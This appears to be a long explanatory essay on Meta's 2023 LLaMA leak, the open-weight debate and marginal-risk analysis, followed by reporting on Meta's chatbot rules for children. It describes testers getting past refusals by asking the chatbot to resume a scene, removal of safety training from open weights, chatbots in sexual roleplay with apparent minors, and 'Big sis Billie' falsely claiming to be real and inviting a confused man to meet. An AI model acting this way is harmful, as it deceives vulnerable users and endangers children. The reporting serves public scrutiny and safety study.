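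As an example, they described asking for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote it. The comparison is of limited value because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, whereas LLaMA, like Galactica, was a base model. Even if Meta had trained LLaMA to refuse, anyone with the weights could have trained the refusals away, so refusals protect the public mainly when the developer keeps the weights private.

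The charge about risk assessment is stronger. Touvron and colleagues had tested LLaMA for harm. They ran about 100,000 prompts through it and found that the largest model's output was the most toxic. In a test of stereotypes in nine categories, LLaMA did slightly better on average than GPT-3 and Meta's earlier model OPT, but worse on religion. On TruthfulQA, the largest model gave true answers 57% of the time. The team admitted that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". None of the tests covered fraud, malware or what would happen if strangers obtained the weights. Meta may have considered those questions privately, but it published no evidence that it did.

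The senators asked Meta nine questions and requested answers by 15 June. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to release. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts.

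Zuckerberg declined to comment when VentureBeat asked him about the letter. At a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". Meta does not appear to have published any answers to the letter's nine questions. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, saw the letter as a threat to open models because politicians could use such pressure to restrict them without passing a law. Meta still released Llama 2 for anyone to download the following month.

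### Was the gate worth having?

Some critics thought that Meta should not have handed out the weights at all. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release a terrible idea, according to The Verge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his newsletter, which CyberScoop quoted, that nobody fully knows what these models can do, so each one that spreads widely is another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability in it. He also thought that Meta was using openness to stand out from its rivals, and that this would push the industry towards less control. Anthropic sells access to its models without releasing their weights, so it had an interest in the question.

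Other critics objected to how Meta screened applicants. The Decoder reported that, according to numerous Reddit users, the company had approved people without asking many questions. These claims are anonymous, and nobody has published the criteria needed to test them. Even strict checks would not have excluded everyone who might leak the weights, but lax ones would have made it much harder for Meta to answer the senators' charge that it "should have known."

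Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, was more sympathetic to Meta, which he thought had tried to strike a better balance between open and closed models. But the leak had put the model "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still lacked proper access while any malicious person who looked for it could get it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, similarly argues that researchers who respected the licence were at a disadvantage to people who ignored it. For example, a team at Stanford University had built a model from LLaMA but was holding back its weights while it talked to Meta. The article concludes that Meta would have done more good by being fully open.

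Presser also thought restricting access was pointless, since determined people could get the files anyway. But his disagreement with Clark was partly about timing, because he accepted that open access might become dangerous within ten years. When people asked him whether he would want strangers experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered, "No, but we're not there yet."

Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, defended the release. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA could help people produce spam and disinformation, but it was smaller and weaker than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than models anyone could already download. He therefore did not consider the risk unacceptable, and thought governments should usually regulate what people do with a technology instead of who can have it. He added that the United Arab Emirates had since backed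 a better open model.

Manning's comparison with existing open models is weaker than his comparison with closed ones. He had in mind GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, while the largest LLaMA has 65 billion. On MMLU, where blind guessing would score 25%, Touvron and colleagues reported 33.6% for GPT-NeoX and 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. Even the 13-billion-weight version scored 46.9%. The leak therefore gave the public a much better model than it had before, though one less capable than those OpenAI and Google were withholding. The Emirati model came out after the leak, so it could not have influenced Meta's decision in February, but its release suggests that a secure gate would have kept models of this quality from the public for only a few months.

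Whether Meta was careless depends on how much harm it expected. If it saw LLaMA as a moderately useful research tool that might produce some extra spam, a licence and an application form were a reasonable compromise, and earlier gated models gave it some grounds for confidence. Vice described the LLaMA leak as the first time a major company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. But Meta had advertised LLaMA as a model that performed like much larger ones and ran on one processor, so it should have expected far more people to want it. If preventing misuse was a serious aim, the company needed a plan for a leak. It could have released the smallest version first, or hosted the largest on its own machines for outside researchers, though hosting would have given them less freedom to experiment.

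## What good and harm followed from the free availability of Llama models?

Critics of the leak mostly predicted fraud and propaganda on a larger scale. Ladish expected personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords). CyberScoop wrote that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful tasks would take technical skill, but using it to produce spam or disinformation was "eminently possible". A month after the leak, the security specialists Schneier and Raghavan (2023) warned in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that a single scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language.

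As far as anyone could see, hobbyists and researchers made use of the weights sooner than criminals did.

### What people built

On 13 March 2023, about ten days after the leak, a Stanford University team announced a model called Alpaca. The team held back its weights while it talked to Meta. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported that they had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, which had 7 billion weights, on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers produced by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The work cost less than $600. In a preliminary test of single requests and replies, Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model.

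The Stanford team showed that teaching a base model such as LLaMA to follow instructions could be cheap once someone else had paid for the more expensive first stage of training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's later Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices for rented processors.

The team limited Alpaca to academic research. Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's centre for research on such models, gave three reasons: LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures. It soon took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, and said the demo had mostly served its purpose. The leak probably did little to make Alpaca possible, because Meta wanted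 to approve applicants such as university laboratories.

The leak mattered more to people without a laboratory. The smallest LLaMA took up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which could run the model with each weight rounded to half a byte, or about 3.5 gigabytes in all. On 11 March Willison used it to run LLaMA on his own laptop from a 4-gigabyte file. Within three days he had collected reports of the same model running on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a fifth-generation Google phone at one second per token. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, he compared the moment to the release of Stable Diffusion, whose users had quickly built new tools around it.

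Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can use it without sending their data to a company, which matters to hospitals and banks. The quality of these models also improved quickly. Downes, in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, quoted Willison's verdict that Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, was "genuinely GPT-4 class". OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the same month as the LLaMA leak. Willison (2026) tested a laptop model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so people who want a capable model on their own machine no longer depend on Meta.

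Open weights let researchers examine and modify a model in ways that a chat page does not allow. When Meta released its earlier model OPT, Pineau told IEEE Spectrum that she expected scientists to "pull it apart" to find its flaws. Kapoor and colleagues list eleven studies that needed open models, including LLaMA and Llama 2. One group found that attacks it had developed on open models also worked against closed ones, which alerted the companies behind the closed models to a weakness in their products. Others studied watermarks for machine-written text, ways to keep models from giving away private information, and cheaper training methods. The list also includes a study of interpretability, or explaining a model's behaviour from its internal parts, but it used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. Much of this research therefore needed open weights, but not Meta's in particular. Some questions, such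 as how bias passes from training text into a model, require the text as well as the weights.

### What misuse came to light

The first documented abuses were offensive but small in scale. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, put the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA on the chat service Discord, where people got it to produce hate speech, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so perfectly secure access controls would not necessarily have stopped him. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, described far-right chatbots that appeared on 4chan after the leak.

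Three months after the leak, U.S. senators wrote to Zuckerberg, citing both Alpaca's false and troubling answers and people who had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Neither example was the organised fraud they feared. They also noted that criminals had already used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing.

The most serious report concerned Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research body, had used a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it had no way to stop people who already had the files. Pineau doubted that the tool achieved much, since its makers had fine-tuned it on only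 100,000 military dialogues. The makers did not disclose whether the army was using it. The case shows that a licence cannot keep a model from a foreign military, but not that China gained an ability it would otherwise have lacked, since Chinese companies were releasing good open models of their own. Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

Meta gave the chat versions of Llama 2 the safety training that LLaMA had lacked, but researchers found that users of open weights can remove such training.

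### Marginal risk: one comparison

A list of abuses cannot settle whether a release did harm, because some of the abusers would have managed without it. Marginal risk corrects for this:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is rarely zero, because people without the new model still have search engines, closed models and older open ones. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six questions and applied them to two misuses, finding software flaws that hackers could exploit and making sexual images of real people without their consent. The second misuse mostly involves image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

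| Question | Finding software flaws | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do what? | Hackers, from individuals to states, search code for weaknesses | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| How bad was it already? | Attackers had free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs existed; one bot had made over 100,000 images of women |
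| What defences existed? | Defenders use the same tools, and firms pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms remove known images, but the software is everywhere |
| What do open models add? | No known case of successful criminal use | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person; many real victims |
| How easy is a better defence? | Fairly easy, since models also help defenders | Hard, since the models run on a phone |
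| What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to good tools | Models already released stay in circulation |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

In a test of the first case, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both found a known flaw in a piece of code, so an attacker gained little from having Llama 2's weights. OpenAI could in principle watch for misuse of ChatGPT, but a criminal's request to check code looks the same as a programmer's.

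Phishing, the harm that critics had predicted most often, resembles the first case. Hazell (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found that criminals could use models like ChatGPT to write personalised phishing emails quickly and cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues objected that he had not examined how well existing protections would work, and that email filters can catch such messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Disinformation has a similar limit, because running the accounts that spread it probably costs more than writing it. Schneier and Raghavan gave a better reason for worry: they thought that scammers are held back more by the time it takes to persuade victims than by the number of emails they can send, and that a model could take over those conversations. Even so, a scammer could use a closed model for many of them.

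Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and judged that only one, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, had answered all six questions. Its evidence pointed mostly to Stable Diffusion. The reviewers stressed that gaps did not make the other studies wrong. The paper's 25 authors included Pineau, at Meta, and employees of Hugging Face and Mozilla, which also favour open models, but its finding on intimate images goes against the lean towards openness that a reader might expect.

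The US telecommunications agency NTIA reached a similar position that July. After reading 332 public comments, the agency concluded in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that the evidence did not justify either restricting open weights or permanently ruling out restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The report covered only models with at least 10 billion weights, which excluded the smallest LLaMA model and Alpaca.

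NTIA's *Background* defines a risk as marginal only if open weights make it greater than closed models do, if it exceeds the risk from other technologies and weaker AI, and if it adds to the risk from models that are already public. Under the last condition, each release in a series could add little risk even if the series adds a great deal. LLaMA's largest version scored almost twice as high on MMLU as the open model before it, a large step by that measure. Once it had leaked, it became part of the baseline, so Llama 2 looked like a small step four months later. NTIA's officials recognized part of this problem and warned that an unsafe open model is not acceptable merely because equally unsafe systems already exist.

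They also admitted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a model capable of causing it had been released. Kapoor and colleagues left out takeover scenarios, in which an AI system escapes human control, and risks nobody has thought of yet. People can therefore learn a good deal about spam from marginal risk, but very little about the danger that pessimists have in mind.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

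The 2024 assessments dealt with much weaker models than today's. Closed models figured in some of the worst incidents reported since. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its closed model, Claude, against about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had used a Chinese open-weight model to fight off an attack by an OpenAI model that had gone out of control. It chose an open model because the makers of closed ones restrict their use for cybersecurity, according to *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The case supports the assumption that open models help defenders too.

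The smaller number of known abuses of open models doesn't show that they are safer, and may partly reflect how hard it is to observe their use. Anthropic could describe the attack because it can see how people use Claude, whereas nobody can see how people use a model on their own computers.

How far open models lag behind closed ones has become a central question. If the lag is short, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will soon be available for download, whatever Meta does. In 2024, commenters gave NTIA estimates ranging from about six months to a year and a half. Stability AI, which releases open models, counted eight months before Llama 2 rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for regulation, gave the longest figure. Reuters wrote in August 2026 that open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek rivalled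 the top American systems. The American government has done little to prepare for a short lag. NTIA's officials had asked for closer monitoring, but in August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources cited by Reuters.

### Meta's case for openness and its partial retreat

With Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta stopped selecting researchers case by case and allowed commercial use, though people still had to fill in a form and accept a licence to download the weights. A year later, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Some were commercial. Meta earns its money from advertising and does not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. He also wanted to avoid building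 Meta's products on a rival's closed system, as the company had to do with Apple's phones.

Zuckerberg defended the safety of open models by arguing that outsiders can inspect them and that large institutions with more computing power can hold small bad actors in check. He also thought secrecy would fail against China, because spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. Relying on large institutions works fairly well against spam, which Meta can filter with better models than most spammers have. It works less well against harms that one person can cause faster than institutions can respond, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen. Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day create new kinds of harm with AI, but he relied on the institutions' greater computing power to contain them.

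Mark Zuckerberg was more guarded in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had recently met with a middling reception. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that Meta would offer selected partners access through its own servers and might open later versions.

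Meta's retreat from open models was short. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and can plan tasks and use other software. Meta trained it using the larger Muse Spark and compressed it to under 20 gigabytes so that it runs on one consumer graphics card, according to Mynavi News' *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開* (2026). Unlike LLaMA's licence, which ruled out commercial use, Glimmer's lets businesses use and change the model with few restrictions, according to Shah's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (2026). Meta also promised to release an open version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks.

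Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models were needed to compete with Chinese ones. Mynavi News describes the balance of power as his basis for safety, which was also his position in 2024. He also opposed policies that would delay new models by even a month. Fortune noted that critics derided the essay as fantastical.

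It is hard to establish why Meta closed Muse Spark. The 2025 letter suggests caution, but in 2026 Zuckerberg gave an organisational reason. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". Commercial motives could also explain the closure, since Meta had spent heavily on its new team and had begun to sell access to its models. Zuckerberg's promise to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases suggests that safety played some part in the decision to reopen. But a company that believed open weights were becoming dangerous would be unlikely to promise to release its stronger model openly so soon after keeping it private.

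### How the 2023 predictions turned out

On the evidence so far, LLaMA has not caused the predicted flood of spam and phishing. Criminals do use language models, but closed ones were also available to them, and the known abuses of LLaMA were few and minor. Schneier and Raghavan's warning is harder to dismiss because it concerned language models in general and the long conversations scammers use to win a victim's trust.

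Clark's forecast was more accurate. He expected more companies to release capable models widely, and they did, starting with Meta. He called this a race to the bottom, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep the weights of their best models private. *Runaway LLaMA* predicted that openness would do more good than harm. That looks right so far for text models, though nobody has tallied the benefits or the harms, and victims of altered images could fairly say it was wrong about image models.

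Two predictions could still come true. Clark feared that someone would discover a dangerous ability in a model that was already widely distributed, and Presser thought open access might become dangerous within ten years, by 2033. Years without serious harm from weaker models are little evidence against either prediction, because each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not. Outsiders usually get to test an open model only when everyone else can download it. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg proposed that companies share unfinished versions with the government during training, which would give one group of outsiders earlier access.

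## What did Meta's chatbot rules allow with children, and who approved them?

Meta could not recall the LLaMA weights, but it runs the chatbots in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on its own servers and can change their behaviour at any time, so how they treat children depends on Meta's choices. Some of these choices became public in August 2025, when Reuters described the chatbot standards it had obtained. New Mexico's attorney general also obtained staff messages about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. A court filing quoting the messages became public in January 2026.

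### What the standards were for

The standards ran to more than 200 pages. In the second stage of a chatbot's training, which Galactica never had, staff and contractors rate its replies. Without common rules, one rater would reward a reply that another would penalise.

Meta's staff wrote in the rules that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", Global News reported. The label meant that the people training the chatbot should not count a reply as a fault, not that the chatbot should produce it. Training would therefore do little to make such replies rarer, and a model is likely to carry on a romantic scene that a user begins unless training has taught it to decline.

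Companies rarely publish rules like these. Willison (2025) called the story "grim", but wrote that such documents are some of the best guides to how these systems can be expected to behave. He wished AI companies would be more open about them.

### Where Meta drew the line with children

The sentence that caused the outcry was "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The next sentence barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that both sentences came from a section on users who describe themselves as children. Meta therefore could not blame the rule on the difficulty of telling a user's age.

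The document illustrated the rule with sample replies for romantic roleplay with a minor. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reported two of them, in which the chatbot narrates physical intimacy with the user but does not describe a sexual act.

A separate rule covered remarks about a child's appearance. Chatbots could tell children they were attractive, and one sample reply praised an eight-year-old's body. They could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chatbots are open to users aged 13 and older, so the staff who wrote these passages had considered children too young to use the chatbots.

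Campaigners objected to the age limit as well as the permission. *Meta's AI Chatbot*, by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, argued that banning such descriptions only for under-13s implied that Meta accepted them for 13- to 17-year-olds. The published passages support this reading, though another passage or policy may have protected teenagers. Meta says its policies prohibited all content that sexualises children.

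The line between romance and sex would have been hard to maintain even if everyone had followed the rules. A contractor can check whether a single reply describes a sexual act, but a romantic conversation develops over many replies, and each one makes a more intimate reply more likely. The rule allowed the chatbot to have a romantic conversation with a child and relied on the chatbot to stop before the conversation became sexual.

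### What else the rules permitted

The standards banned hate speech, encouragement to break the law, and definitive legal, medical or financial advice. But they made an exception for statements that demean people based on characteristics such as race, and one example of an acceptable response was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could also write falsehoods if they labelled them false, such as an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection.

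Horwitz found a looser rule on accuracy. A chatbot was allowed to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Meta does put a general warning about inaccuracy at the start of chats.

Other entries were very precise. The standards dealt separately with three similar requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, and for one of them suggested that the chatbot could refuse by producing a picture of her holding an enormous fish. This case-by-case treatment of awkward requests makes it harder to believe that the passages on children were careless drafting.

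Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and one that produces it. She said the law has not settled what follows from the difference, but morally and technically it is "clearly a different question". Her point applies strongly to the rules on children, because Meta's own software produced these replies, whereas moderators usually have to find harmful posts among billions written by users.

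### Who approved the standards, and Meta's reply

Legal, public policy and engineering staff at Meta, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards, according to the document, which Meta accepts is genuine. The approvals do not show who wrote the passages on children, which of the approvers read them, or whether anyone objected at the time.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that such conversations with children never should have been allowed. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about the document in August 2025. Stone acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the updated document.

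Stone's explanation is possible, since senior staff may have approved such a long document without studying each example. But the passages on children consisted of a rule, a limit and several samples showing where the limit fell, and contractors were working from them. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to spend more time with its chatbots. Horwitz concluded from the document and these interviews that Meta had treated romantic overtures as a feature of the product.

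### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The written rules did not settle how the chatbots would behave. Reporters had begun testing the chatbots months before the document became public. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* appeared in April 2025. After hearing from people close to Meta that staff were worried, the newspaper's reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months with Meta AI and user-created characters. Some test accounts were registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds, and others to adults.

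Both kinds of chatbot took part in sexual roleplay with users who presented themselves as minors, and sometimes led it. Meta AI did so even when a tester began by stating their age and school grade. It also did so in celebrities' licensed voices, although people familiar with the deals said Meta had assured the celebrities that it would prevent this. Adult accounts could have romantic or sexual conversations with characters presented as children. The Journal found that the vast majority of the characters Meta had approved and recommended as "popular" would enter sexual scenarios with adults.

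Meta AI often refused, or tried to steer a young user towards something innocent such as building a snowman. Testers could regularly get past this by asking the chatbot to return to the earlier scene. This probably worked because the scene was still in the text that the model was continuing, even after a refusal.

Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman described the use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who "spend hours" manipulating the products. He was right that the tests could not show how often real children had such conversations. Nobody outside Meta can measure that, and the Journal reported that the chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users. The claim that it took hours is less convincing, because a Meta employee had written in an internal note that testers could get inappropriate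 replies "within a few prompts", even after telling the chatbot that they were 13.

Meta made changes anyway, as Fortune (2025) also reported. It built a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. This brought the chatbot closer to the standards, which allowed romance with a child but forbade descriptions of sexual acts. So Meta had examined the problem in the spring of 2025 and fixed the part that broke its written rules, but it kept the rule allowing romance until Reuters asked about it in August. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the rule was an unnoticed drafting error.

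The change also depended on the birth date a user had given Instagram. The Journal later found that Meta AI often still allowed sexual fantasies with users who merely said they were underage. A child who had registered with a false birth date, as many do to get an account, would have had little protection.

### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published a broader assessment on 28 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters report. It worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm laboratory, which studies technology and mental health. Testers used teenagers' accounts, some set to age 14, to talk to Meta AI and its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. The conversations covered subjects including self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, sexual content and hate speech.

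Common Sense Media's assessment, *Meta AI*, found that the filters for sexual content on teenagers' accounts were much better than before Meta's changes, though they did not block every explicit roleplay. They also missed a conversation in which a supposed 14-year-old described abuse by a teacher without using explicit words. Meta reduced the problem within months once it tried, so it could probably have done so before launch.

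The results on mental health were worse. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a Senate subcommittee that only about one in five conversations led to an appropriate offer of crisis help, even when the tester clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. Some chatbots joined in planning a suicide. Meta AI stored details about extreme dieting in its memory of a user and brought them up in later conversations. In other cases, Meta AI told teenagers asking for ordinary support only that it could not help.

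Torney directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, which had a stake in the results because it was campaigning for Meta to close companion chatbots to everyone under 18. Its testers also chose prompts likely to expose faults. But The Washington Post reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results, according to Torney. He added that on 12 September, after Meta had announced improvements, testers still got replies that went along with signs of an eating disorder. The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI on Instagram Reportedly Facilitated Suicide and Eating Disorder Roleplay* notes that this evidence comes from structured tests, not confirmed harm to an identified user.

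Torney also said that when Common Sense Media sent its findings to Meta two business days before publication, only the company's crisis communications team responded. At other AI companies, he said, the product safety team usually responds. He took this as proof of Meta's priorities, but it is weak evidence at most, since the safety team may have been working on the findings without contacting him.

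These failures mattered more because of where Meta put its chatbots. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI pointed out in Tech Policy Press that young people previously had to find and download a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI. Meta's chatbots appeared in the same inbox as messages from friends, and Torney said users could not turn Meta AI off.

### Meta's own test of an unreleased chatbot

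Journalists at first misreported the figures from one of Meta's own tests. On 16 February 2026, Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified for New Mexico about an internal Meta report dated 6 June 2025. Meta's staff had carried out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to PWS, the chatbot failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% on sexual and violent crime and hate content, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm.

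NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* presents these as failures of the chatbots that children were using. But Meta said the figures came from a product whose release it had halted because of the results, and the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) describes the product as unreleased.

The episode partly favours Meta. The company tested a chatbot before launch, found serious faults and held it back, which is what its critics wished it had done with the earlier ones. The failure rates also show that it is hard to stop a language model from producing forbidden replies under pressure, even when a company wants to. But Meta had not written a good rule for conversations with children, which was easy by comparison.

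### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The chatbot standards also affected adults. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost walking in his neighbourhood. In March 2025 he set out to visit a woman he had met on Facebook Messenger. The woman was a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", based on an earlier character the company had made with the model Kendall Jenner.

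His family gave Reuters the transcript, which is about a thousand words long. According to Horwitz, Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romantic roleplay. The chatbot nonetheless began flirting with him and said it had feelings for him. It then proposed a meeting, told him it was real when he repeatedly asked, and gave him an invented New York address and a door code.

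His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and the police said they could not stop him. On the evening of 25 March he hurried off in the dark to catch a train and fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck. He died three days later. The death certificate gives the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck.

The transcript shows why he was travelling, but not that the chatbot caused his fall, which could have happened on any evening walk. He probably would not have been there without the invitation, though. Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people.

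Meta warned at the top of the chat that AI had generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, and it put the letters "AI" in small type under the character's name. But the first few messages pushed the warning off the screen, and a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, appeared beside the character's picture. Someone with a clear mind might still have understood that the character was not a person. Wongbandue's daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real.

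His case undermines Meta's defence that only determined manipulators get such replies. Wongbandue's first message was just the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot began flirting in its reply. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter tested Big sis Billie and other Meta characters and found that they still proposed romance unless firmly turned down, and often suggested meeting in person.

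Teenagers faced the same risk. Horwitz found no rule in the standards against a chatbot claiming to be real or proposing a meeting. Common Sense Media lists Big sis Billie among the characters open to teenagers. Its testers met characters that claimed to have families, and one that claimed to have seen the tester, who was posing as a teenager, in the school hallway. During the Journal's tests, a character presented as a high-school student suggested meeting a reporter at a real café within six blocks of the reporter.

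### What Meta's safety staff had warned about

Some of the warnings in the New Mexico filing came about a year before the Journal began its tests. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors, according to a Reuters report on the filing carried by Newsmax. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them because "it sexualizes minors". They were discussing adults talking to childlike characters, a different danger from children talking to chatbots, although press accounts often conflate the two.

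Safety staff had also warned that Meta's looser rules would give underage users access to sexual roleplay, people familiar with the discussions told the Journal. One employee wrote that Meta "should not be testing these capabilities on youth" whose brains were still developing, because nobody knew how attachments to fictional chatbots affect mental health. According to messages in the filing that two employees exchanged in March 2024, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be able to use.

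Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, worried in an email that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and added that a backlash from society was inevitable.

These messages were written at the time, so they are better evidence than memories offered to journalists later, but New Mexico's lawyers chose them to win a case. The state argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". A jury found against Meta in March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the lawsuit was mainly about the safety of Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict does not establish who made which decisions about chatbots.

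### What Zuckerberg reportedly wanted

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. His instructions are known only from other people's accounts, some written at the time and others given to reporters later.

| When | What he reportedly wanted or decided | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | He was upset that the chatbot team was playing it too safe | Product managers told staff, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal |
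| February 2024 | No explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and no romance between adults and characters under 18 | A message from an unnamed employee, in the New Mexico filing |
| 20 February 2024 | Fewer restrictions than staff had proposed, and "racier" conversation for adults | A summary of a meeting, in the filing |
| By March 2024 | No parental controls for the chatbots | An employee repeating what product leaders had said, in the filing |
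| 2024 | He scolded managers for rolling out companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made them boring | Two people who spoke to Horwitz |
| Late 2024 | After first refusing to limit companions to older teenagers, he agreed to bar teenagers' accounts from characters made by users | Employees and documents from the time, reported by the Journal |

The Journal's sources traced the change of direction to a 2023 competition at Defcon, a hackers' conference, where contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to manipulate than its rivals', but also more boring. According to these sources, Zuckerberg's displeasure led the company to loosen its rules and exempt romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content. He later reportedly told managers, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this."

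If that account is right, Meta had a cautious chatbot and deliberately made it less cautious to attract users. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to keep people using a product is to prey on their desire to be seen and affirmed. Meta denied to the Journal that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards, and it declined to comment on his directives when Horwitz asked.

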